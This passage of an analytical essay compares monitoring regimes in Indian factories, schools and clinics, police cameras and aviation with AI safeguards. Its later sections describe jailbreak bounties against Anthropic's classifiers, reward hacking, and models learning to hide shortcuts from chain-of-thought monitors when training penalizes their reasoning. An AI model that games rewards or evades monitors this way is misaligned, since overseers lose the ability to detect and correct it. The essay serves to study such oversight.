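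Although reports became much more honest, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's records suggest this was because it rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70 percent where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest report, and they made nearly all the reductions. The deterrence model predicts this pattern, although the researchers didn't randomly assign the severity of penalties.

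Duflo and colleagues also couldn't test the four reforms separately. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably had a separate effect. The researchers argue that the other reforms depended on one another. Auditors could take the higher pay without doing better work if nobody rechecked it, and rechecks would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

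In a companion experiment, which the same team published in 2018, the regulator inspected a random set of plants much more often. It cited more of those plants for violations but was no more likely to impose costly penalties, and average pollution didn't fall significantly.

### Smokestack monitors without new penalties

A plant can run its filters for an inspection and turn them off afterward. A continuous emissions monitor, a sensor inside the smokestack that transmits readings around the clock, should make this trick useless. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, tested such monitors in Surat, where 94 percent of the 373 plants in their sample made textiles. Plants had to buy the devices, which typically cost between $2,800 and $4,200. A lottery assigned 141 plants to install them early and 139 to install them last. By mid-2019,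 97 percent of the early group was sending data to the regulator and none of the late group was.

Starting in March 2018, the regulator used the data to send automatic texts and emails each week to the five plants with the worst emissions, if their readings were above the limit. Because the messages went to at most five plants, most plants above the limit had little reason to expect even a text. A plant that stayed on the list got a letter the next week, then a meeting, and after four weeks a visit from an official who took a sample by hand. Only the hand sample could lead to a penalty, because the law didn't accept monitor readings as evidence.

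In hand samples taken at the end of the trial, average particle concentration was 185 milligrams per cubic meter. The early group's average was about 20 milligrams lower than the late group's, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of 75 to a rise of 35. A second analysis, which used logarithms to give less weight to extreme readings, put the early group about 5 percent higher and made a reduction of more than about 14 percent unlikely. Trained observers also rated the smoke by comparing its color with a chart, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. The early group didn't spend significantly more on pollution control.

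By the end, about 40 percent of the late group had also installed monitors, though without sending data to the regulator. If owners ran cleaner plants because they could see their own readings, the comparison would understate the benefit. Greenstone and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it was unclear whether the monitors had reduced emissions. In a later paper on Surat, the same team wrote that the monitors alone had no effect. That is a little stronger than the data allow, though a large effect does look unlikely.

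The plants paid the vendors who calibrated the monitors, which also recreated the auditors' old conflict of interest. In 2017 the regulator noticed that the readings were consistently lower than earlier manual inspections had suggested. Independent recalibration showed that true emissions were much higher.

### The same monitors with a market

The follow-up trial kept the monitors and changed the rules for some plants. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) covers 318 plants around Surat that burned coal or other solid fuels, all of which had to install monitors. The researchers chose 162 by lottery to join a new emissions market, and the other 156 stayed under the old regulations.

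In the market, the regulator capped the total weight of particles the plants could emit. The cap started at 280 tons a month and fell to 170. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The regulator gave away 80 percent of the permits and offered the rest at auction, and plants could trade them. After each period of four to six weeks, the regulator compared every plant's measured emissions with its permits and fined any plant that didn't have enough.

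The fine was 200 rupees for each missing permit, while permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees, so cheating cost more than 12 times as much as complying. The regulator had little discretion about whether to respond, because it took the fine from a deposit that each plant had paid in advance. In the first period, two plants didn't buy enough permits, and the regulator fined both. When one of them failed to post its deposit, the regulator shut it down. The plant reopened two weeks later, after paying a penalty of more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

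The market's designers anticipated that a plant might still be tempted to unplug its monitor, so they made missing data cost the plant money. They replaced missing readings with high estimates, which rose further as the share of missing data grew.

Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 percent of the time. Before the market, only 66 percent of the same plants had met the old limit on concentration, though that was a different kind of rule. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the comparison group, depending on how missing readings are filled in. Readings were missing more often at comparison plants, especially early on. Greenstone and his colleagues also estimate that trading made it 11 percent cheaper to reach a given level of emissions, because plants that could cut pollution cheaply did more of the cutting. They put the value of the lives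 saved at no less than 25 times the cost of the market.

These two trials come close to the four-way comparison that would show whether a tool is a substitute or a complement. They cover plants that sent no data, plants that sent data under the old rules, and plants that sent data under the new ones. The missing group would have the market without the monitors, which was impossible in Surat because nobody could have calculated the fines. Greenstone and colleagues mention a near example, an earlier particulate market in Chile. Regulators there couldn't measure emissions well enough, so they made plants hold permits for the capacity of their boilers. Plants got no credit for cleaning their smoke, and the market was eventually disbanded. The Chilean market wasn't a randomized experiment, but it suggests that the monitors and the new incentives in Surat depended on each other about equally.

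The market also changed several rules at once by making permits tradable, limiting the total weight of emissions instead of their concentration, tightening the overall cap and setting fines by formula. A simpler reform that let the regulator fine plants based on monitor readings might have achieved much of the same reduction, although probably at a higher cost to the plants. Gujarat is now setting up a second market, in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, a report on the science news site SciDev.Net.

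### Cameras for teachers, time stamps for nurses

Seva Mandir, a nongovernmental organization in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, ran village schools in which teachers missed about 40 percent of school days. It began recording attendance daily with cameras and paying teachers according to how often they came. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) compared schools randomly chosen for this program with schools where nothing changed. Absence fell by 21 percentage points, and children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

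*Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna 2005), an earlier paper on the program, reports absence rates of 42 percent in the 60 comparison schools and 22 percent in the program schools. These figures come from unannounced visits to both groups, so they don't depend on the cameras. Teachers who came to school were as likely to be teaching in the program schools as in the comparison schools, so the program didn't just get teachers to come in and be photographed. A year after the program began, children in the program schools were 40 percent more likely to be admitted to regular schools.

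No school had cameras without the new pay rule, so the lottery can't separate their effects. The researchers tried to separate them with a statistical model of how teachers decide whether to go to work. One more day of attendance didn't always earn a teacher the same amount, which helps to show how strongly teachers responded to money. In a draft of the same paper, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010) concluded that the financial incentive alone could explain the whole difference between the groups. This is good evidence that pay mattered, but it relies on the model's assumptions. Seva Mandir also couldn't have tied pay to attendance without the cameras or some other trustworthy record.

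The change in the titles is telling. In 2005 the paper was called *Monitoring Works*, and by 2010 it was *Incentives Work*.

Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses, with very different results. The nurses staffed subcenters, small rural clinics for basic care, which a 2003 survey had found closed 56 percent of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) covers 72 single-nurse clinics. Seva Mandir monitored 33 of them on Mondays and used the other 39 as a comparison. In a separate experiment, it monitored the second nurse three days a week at 16 two-nurse clinics and left 12 others unmonitored.

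A monitored nurse had to stamp and sign a register three times a day, using a machine that printed the date and time. A password and a locked case protected the machine against tampering. In February 2006, the district's chief medical officer announced that a nurse who was absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. Seva Mandir collected the registers, but the local health centers that supervised the nurses had to verify their excuses and make the deductions.

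At first the scheme seemed to work very well. From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors to the single-nurse clinics found the nurse present on 59 percent of monitored days, compared with 30 percent in the comparison group. From November to June 2007, the figure was 43 percent in both groups. The early gap is somewhat uncertain, because visits to comparison clinics began only in September 2006. But attendance among monitored nurses clearly fell, and by July 2007 only about a quarter of them were at work on Mondays. The second nurses at the larger clinics had also lost their early advantage by the end.

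The official records showed more "exempt days," when a nurse was supposedly doing other official work, and more days when the machine was broken, but no rise in absences. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, which the nurses had told Seva Mandir they would do. A nurse whose machine failed didn't have to stamp until she got a replacement, and she couldn't get one if she stayed away from the clinic. In September 2007, Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office.

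No repair policy could fix the exempt days, because a nurse couldn't keep claiming them unless her supervisors approved the claims or at least let them pass. The number of official meetings hadn't increased, but nurses reported more surveys and vaccination work in the field, where nobody could check on them. Banerjee and his colleagues think that the health officials faced pressure from the nurses and found it less embarrassing to excuse them than to cancel a program that required them to come to work only half the time. The penalties remained in the rules, but hardly any nurses received one.

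In the model's terms, the probability of a response fell to nearly zero. Broken machines also reduced detection, but unannounced visitors still documented the absences, and the district's chief medical officer received graphs showing the rise in exempt days. The scheme had included new penalties from the start, so the institutional remedy failed as much as the tool did. Even while the scheme worked, it had little effect on patients. Clinics that were open treated no more people than before, possibly because villagers had already given up on them.

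The obvious difference between the two programs is that Seva Mandir employed the teachers and could adjust their pay itself, but had to rely on others to punish the nurses. Many of the nurses also had tenured government jobs, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because nobody randomly assigned them to employers. Still, Banerjee and colleagues have unusually direct evidence of how officials disabled the nurses' scheme, because they could compare the excuses in the registers with what visitors found at the clinics.

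### Police body cameras

Cities bought body cameras for police partly in the hope that officers would use less force if they knew they were on video. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) tested this in Washington, DC, with 2,224 officers, some of whom got cameras by lottery. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, civilian complaints, other police activity and court outcomes.

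This result surprised many people. The most cited study until then, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, was a 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, which suggested that cameras had a calming effect. Rialto is a much smaller city than Washington, and its police department may have differed in how officers used the cameras or what supervisors did with the video.

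Later reviews that combine many camera studies also disagree somewhat. In a 2020 review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that summarizes social research, Lum and colleagues found no consistent effect on the use of force but some reduction in complaints. In a 2021 benefit-cost analysis, Williams and colleagues estimated that cameras reduce the use of force by nearly 10 percent and complaints by about 17 percent. A 10 percent effect would be valuable across a whole country, and a trial in one city could easily miss it. The decline in complaints is harder to interpret, because officers may behave better on camera, but some civilians may also not file weak complaints when there is video.

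Under the deterrence model, one explanation for Washington's result is that officers saw little chance that anyone would watch a given video and punish them for it. But the trial didn't vary the disciplinary rules, so it can't confirm this. Officers may already have been behaving about as well as they were going to, or may have stopped noticing the cameras. Officers without cameras also worked alongside colleagues who had them, which could have improved behavior in both groups and hidden an effect. A much better test would give cameras to some police districts, require supervisors in others to review a random sample of incidents, and do both in the rest.

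### How far the results reach

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the audit reforms, the emissions market and the teachers' program caused the improvements that followed them. It is harder to tell which part of each program was responsible, because researchers usually tested several changes together. The research in Surat comes closest to separating the effect of the monitors from that of the incentive, but the evidence on monitors alone comes from an earlier trial with a wide margin of error.

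The length of a trial also affects its results. If Banerjee and his colleagues had stopped after six months, they would have reported that time stamps and penalties nearly doubled nurses' attendance. The audit trial lasted two years and the market trial about a year and a half, including a long closure for COVID-19. Officials and plant owners may have needed more time than that to find ways around the new rules.

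None of the trials can show whether the same results would hold at an AI company. Hundreds of factories took part in the Indian experiments, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, far too few for a randomized trial among them to be very informative. Researchers in India could also check the results independently, by sampling smoke or visiting a clinic. Some of the harms AI monitors are supposed to prevent are rare or hard to observe, so a trial might not reveal whether a monitor had prevented any. In Surat, a government agency received the readings and set the fines, whereas an AI company often runs its own monitor and decides what to do about an alert, an arrangement none of these experiments tested.

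## Laboratory tests of AI classifiers and monitors

AI companies can test their safeguards far more intensively than the regulator in Surat could test its smokestack monitors. They can attack a classifier hundreds of thousands of times and count how many attacks get through, or compare two training runs that differ in one respect. Such tests measure detection well, but they rarely involve anyone who has to decide what to do about an alert.

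### Training and placing a classifier

Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safety training. The main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers' training begins with a "constitution," a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For example, the list permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

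A language model without safety training then writes a large number of requests and answers of each kind. Software translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak styles, so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. Engineers also include ordinary harmless conversations to keep the classifier from flagging everything about chemistry. They then train a language model on these labeled examples until it can tell the two kinds apart.

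The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it, and after each word or piece of a word it estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. On one collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, for example, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A company that uses this method decides how many harmless customers it is willing to turn away before it knows how many attackers it will stop.

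### The 2025 results

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on all ten of its test questions, and nobody found one. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent success to an error in how Anthropic had deployed the system. The classifier had flagged the text, but the software around it had failed to stop all of it.

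The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then improved the training data and reset the thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the new version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time against a model with only its safety training, and 4.4 percent of the time against the same model with classifiers. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

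In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past the classifiers on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

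Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product. Participants immediately learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and the classifiers stayed the same all week. The company wrote that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and repair weaknesses quickly. Both measures depend on employees carrying them out, which the demonstration didn't test.

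Even a partly successful defense may be very useful. The best participant in the bounty program got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore imagine an attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. They offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because a method that works on one step probably works on the others too.

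### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses much less compute. It starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes internally as it writes, so running the probe adds almost no computation. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The software combines the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block.

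The team compared this design with three others. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer (2025) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
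| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier (final design) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final design requires roughly 1 percent extra computation, and reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The table supports a smaller reduction in refusals, of about a third, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic.

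The gain in security is likely but not certain. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none at that rate. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the last two designs in the table, but experts working outside the bounty program found some for the third design, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty tests a system only against the people who sign up for it, and a determined government or criminal group might do better.

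That doubt does not apply to the savings, which affect whether a company will keep its classifiers on. If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, an extra 23.7 percent would cost it $237 million, while an extra 1 percent would cost $10 million. An executive looking for savings therefore has far less reason to switch off the new system. In this way a cheaper classifier can substitute for a change in incentives, as the better smoke detector did for the factory manager.

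### Reading a model's reasoning

These classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a model. A chain-of-thought monitor looks for misbehavior by the model itself, such as cheating on a programming task.

Such cheating often arises in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. In 2025 OpenAI found that its models often stated such plans in their reasoning, in phrases like "Let's hack," and that another model could flag them effectively. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and final answers.

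The method depends on training that doesn't reward the model for leaving things out of its reasoning. Suppose the scoring software deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the deduction by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. The second option also keeps the points that the shortcut earns, so training will tend to favor it. OpenAI found that models under strong pressure of this kind can learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave.

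In OpenAI's experiments, mild pressure on agents' reasoning made them both more capable and better behaved. A team that grades a model's reasoning may therefore see better results for a while, which makes the rule against doing so harder to keep.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally broke this rule. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

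Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61 percent refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common.

If shortcuts also became 26 percent more common during training, then for every 100 at the start, including 11 that the model did not mention in its reasoning, there were 126 at the end, including 46 that it did not mention. The number that a reader of the reasoning would miss had quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the problem by those mentions would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse. A good monitor could still have caught almost two-thirds of the shortcuts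 at the end of training.

In a comparable run where the scoring software could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Two small runs can't show how much exposure a large model could tolerate. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Similar accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

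*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, collects several accidents of this type that Anthropic has disclosed. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring software in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller error, which Anthropic noticed. The accident with an older model, Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid such training.

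Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that one person could have noticed the error in the earlier models in a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks to set up. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a random check of 100 has a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so a check of 100 would almost certainly have missed it.

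Redwood doesn't treat these accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring when it assessed its models' risks. One of the post's authors also guesses that other features of Anthropic's training did more than the accidents to make its models' reasoning less revealing.

The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring. But OpenAI has reported that it also graded reasoning by accident, despite a policy against doing so. A new automated system found the problem in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*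 concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern the accidents would otherwise have caused.

Chain-of-thought monitoring therefore seems to depend on organizational discipline, and three leading developers have had lapses. Judging by OpenAI's results, small lapses may do little damage. Developers can also automate some of this discipline. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the score changes. Software can run this check on every training task, but somebody has to insist that teams use it and fix the problems it finds.

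Companies also need to measure whether a model's reasoning remains informative. OpenAI has published many of its tests for this, with code, so that other developers can use them. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

### When keeping the rule isn't enough

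Even if a company keeps its models' reasoning out of the scoring, training could still reward violations that a monitor misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes a model that earns reward for completing a task and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The analysis closely resembles the deterrence model for polluting factories. Suppose a task is worth 10 points, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent, which adds 5 points on average. If the penalty is 20 points, breaking the rule increases the model's average reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in four.

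The software imposes this penalty every time, so no official has to be persuaded to do it. But Baum argues that more training can make the model better at evading the monitor, which lowers the chance of detection and makes violations worthwhile. He also argues that even when nobody grades the reasoning, training can favor motivated reasoning, in which the model finds a justification for what earns reward. A monitor might find nothing incriminating in a chain of thought that wrongly concludes that the rule doesn't apply.

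Baum's argument is about incentives and doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. OpenAI reports that its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, though it expects this could change.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to use a monitor in training without teaching the model to evade it. When the monitor detects cheating, the method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. Developers delete those parameters after training. In experiments, this could also prevent some kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, but if the method also works on large models, developers will have less reason to penalize models in ways that teach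 them to hide their cheating.

### How many alerts are real

Most alerts were false in the earlier example of a million sessions a day, because so few sessions were harmful. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

(threat rate × detection rate) / (threat rate × detection rate + harmless rate × false-positive rate).

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges a day, and one in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that its classifier catches 95 percent of these attempts, about the share that Anthropic's classifiers blocked in the 2025 automated test. It also flags 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, which is presumably almost all harmless.

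| Real threats a day | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 5,010 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 510 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 5,950 | 950 | 16% |

In the first case, only about one alert in 530 is real. Perfect detection would add just half a real alert a day, whereas cutting false positives by 90% would raise the share of real alerts almost tenfold.

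A company that only wants to block answers can tolerate the first case. About 5,000 harmless requests a day are refused, and no employee has to read them. If the company also wants to ban attackers or report them to the police, reviewers have to find the nine or ten real attacks among these alerts. At three minutes per alert, that takes 250 hours a day, or about 31 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Without the second classifier, they would have to review everything the first-stage probe sends on, which is 5.5 percent of traffic, and the company would need more than 3,400 reviewers.

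Each of the remaining 31 reviewers reads 160 alerts a day and sees a real one about once every three working days. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99.8 percent of the time, so a manager who judges reviewers by speed or overall accuracy will reward careless reviewers.

Grouping alerts by user could help, as Anthropic suggested after its public demonstration, because an attacker usually tries many times. But false positives aren't randomly distributed among users. If they were, and the 10 million exchanges came from 2 million users with five each, the chance that even one harmless user got three or more false positives in a day would be about 1 in 400. In practice, a chemistry student may trigger the classifier all week, so somebody who can tell a student from an attacker still has to review the alerts.

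### Coverage, authority and commercial pressure

In a laboratory test, the tool checks everything the researchers give it, but in a company some traffic may never reach it. Großmann cites recent audits by Rein and Kaufman that found gaps in what deployed monitoring systems cover. Before the Hugging Face breach, some monitors weren't switched on. Anthropic's tests also used preset questions in a chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers might perform differently elsewhere. AI agents, for example, read web pages and files that may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Großmann cites a study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which classifiers meant to detect such instructions did little better than chance against some attacks.

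The tests also end once the system flags or blocks something. They don't show whether a reviewer who finds a real threat can suspend a paying customer or has to ask a manager who may say no. A company could test this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous sessions in its own traffic and recording how many reach a reviewer, how long that takes and how often someone with authority agrees to act. Like the engineers who rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat, the people who plant the sessions should probably not work for the team they are testing.

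Commercial pressure is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of one model. At its release in June 2026, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 except when its safety classifiers trigger. In those cases, it scores about the same as the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted a visible loss of performance for safety, but no laboratory test could show whether it would do so again if customers began leaving for a rival without such classifiers.

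## The record of tools in wide use

Airlines, video sites, employers and software developers have used safety tools for years under commercial pressure that laboratory tests lack. Their records show what organizations do with a tool after a trial ends. They are weaker evidence than the Indian experiments, because nobody assigned the tools at random and new rules often took effect at the same time.

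### Ground-proximity warnings

In the 1960s and 1970s, many airline passengers died when qualified crews flew working planes into mountains or the sea, often in cloud or darkness, without realizing how close they were. Aviation specialists call this controlled flight into terrain.

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while descending toward Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* describes a misunderstanding between the crew and a controller, who cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet and assumed the controller was watching on radar, while the controller assumed the crew would keep clear of the ground. On the way down, the captain noticed the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch,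 but the crew decided the limit didn't apply to a flight with clearance. According to AeroSafety World's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'*, a horn warned the crew at 100 feet above the ground, and the plane crashed about six seconds later.

The FAA ordered airlines to install a better warning device, the ground-proximity warning system, by December 1975. It measures the plane's height above the ground by radio, and if that height is shrinking too fast, a recorded voice tells the crew to pull up. The device detects the danger, and the pilots have to respond. They don't need anyone's permission to climb, and they will probably die if they ignore a real warning, so they have much better reasons to respond than the factory manager who lost part of her bonus whenever she stopped the line.

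NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, reports that large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the mandate and 2 a year in the mid-1970s. It also says that no passenger died in such a crash of a large jet in US airspace between the mandate and 2006. The second claim can't be quite right, because in 1978 a Boeing 727 flew into the water while approaching Pensacola, Florida, and three passengers drowned.

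The Pensacola plane had the device, and it worked. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992), a letter from the board that investigates American air accidents, explains that the pilots heard "pull up" and thought they were only descending too fast, so the captain slowed the descent instead of climbing. In 1989 a Boeing 707 hit a ridge in the Azores six and a half seconds after its warning began, killing all 144 people on board. It would have cleared the ridge if it had been about 100 feet higher. The early devices used the same two words for four different dangers, so the crew had to work out what was wrong before deciding what to do.

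A better device could help with this step too. By 1979 at least one manufacturer sold a model that named the danger, for instance by announcing "terrain," and the NTSB asked the FAA to require this. The FAA refused in 1987, saying the existing rules were adequate if crews followed proper procedures. Later models also took the plane's speed into account, which could have given the crew in the Azores as much as 28 seconds. But by 1992 the FAA's minimum standard hadn't changed in more than 15 years. The mandate had put a device in every airliner but gave airlines little reason to buy a better one, and many airliners met only the minimum.

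The early devices also measured only the distance straight down, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet with a working device hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. An improved system reached the market in 1996. It uses satellites to find the plane's position and compares that position with a map of the world's terrain. According to the NBAA, it gives a first caution about 60 seconds before impact and an order to pull up at about 30 seconds. The older devices gave 20 seconds of warning or less.

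### The operators who objected

*Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (FAA, 2000) made the improved system compulsory for airliners and most other turbine-powered planes with at least six passenger seats, and gave existing planes until March 2005 to comply. NBAA asked for an exemption for private and corporate flights, arguing that companies should choose equipment to suit their own missions. Another association wanted the rule to cover only large passenger jets.

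The FAA turned them down, mainly because a study of 44 crashes into terrain by private and corporate planes concluded that the new system would have prevented 95 percent of them. Thirty-three of the 44 planes were turboprops, which the FAA had left out of an earlier mandate because experts believed they could climb away from danger quickly. The FAA did exempt planes used for skydiving and for crop dusting, which is done within 50 feet of the ground, where the alarm would sound constantly.

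If the FAA had left the decision to operators, many would probably have waited, because the equipment costs money and any one operator rarely crashes. Pilots don't buy the equipment, so it took a legal requirement to get it into planes. Once it was there, their wish to survive was mostly enough to make them respond to its warnings.

*SE001* (Potter, 2006), an FAA report written about a year after the deadline, found that no US-registered plane with the new system had ever crashed into terrain. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that, for Western-built jets with more than 40 seats, the worldwide rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell 94 percent over 20 years, while the share of flights with terrain warnings and modern navigation computers rose from 68 to 99 percent.

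### Separating the device from everything else

Airbus's figures are consistent with the equipment having caused nearly all of the fall in crashes into terrain. The share of flights without it fell from 32 percent to 1 percent. If the equipment prevented every such crash, and the remaining flights without it kept crashing at the old rate, the overall rate would have fallen by 97 percent. The match is rough, because Airbus averages crash rates over ten years. But the planes without the equipment were presumably also the oldest, and the airlines that replaced them may have improved their training too. Airbus has an interest in crediting technology because it sells new planes, but it says that regulation, training and a strong safety culture also contributed.

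Crashes in which pilots lose control of the plane provide a rough check, since a terrain warning can't prevent them. Their fatal rate fell by 72 percent over the same 20 years. If training, regulation and culture alone had reduced crashes into terrain by the same proportion, there would have been 28 at the end for every 100 at the start. There were actually 6, so on that assumption the equipment prevented nearly four-fifths of the 28. This may well be an underestimate, because loss-of-control crashes also fell thanks to flight-control computers that keep pilots from putting the plane into a dangerous position. But the calculation assumes that better training helps equally with both kinds of crash, which nobody has shown.

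The effect of the warning devices is harder to isolate in the 1970s. Besides ordering the devices after the TWA crash, the FAA clarified what pilots must do after receiving a clearance, had controllers state altitude limits, set up a system for reporting hazards before they caused accidents, and modified airport radar to alert controllers when a plane strayed from its expected altitude. Each of these changes could have prevented the TWA crash or one like it. They and the device requirement all took effect within a few years of one another and applied to every airline, so no group of airlines got the device without the new rules. In Gujarat, by contrast, half the plants stayed under the old audit system, which provided a comparison group for the reforms.

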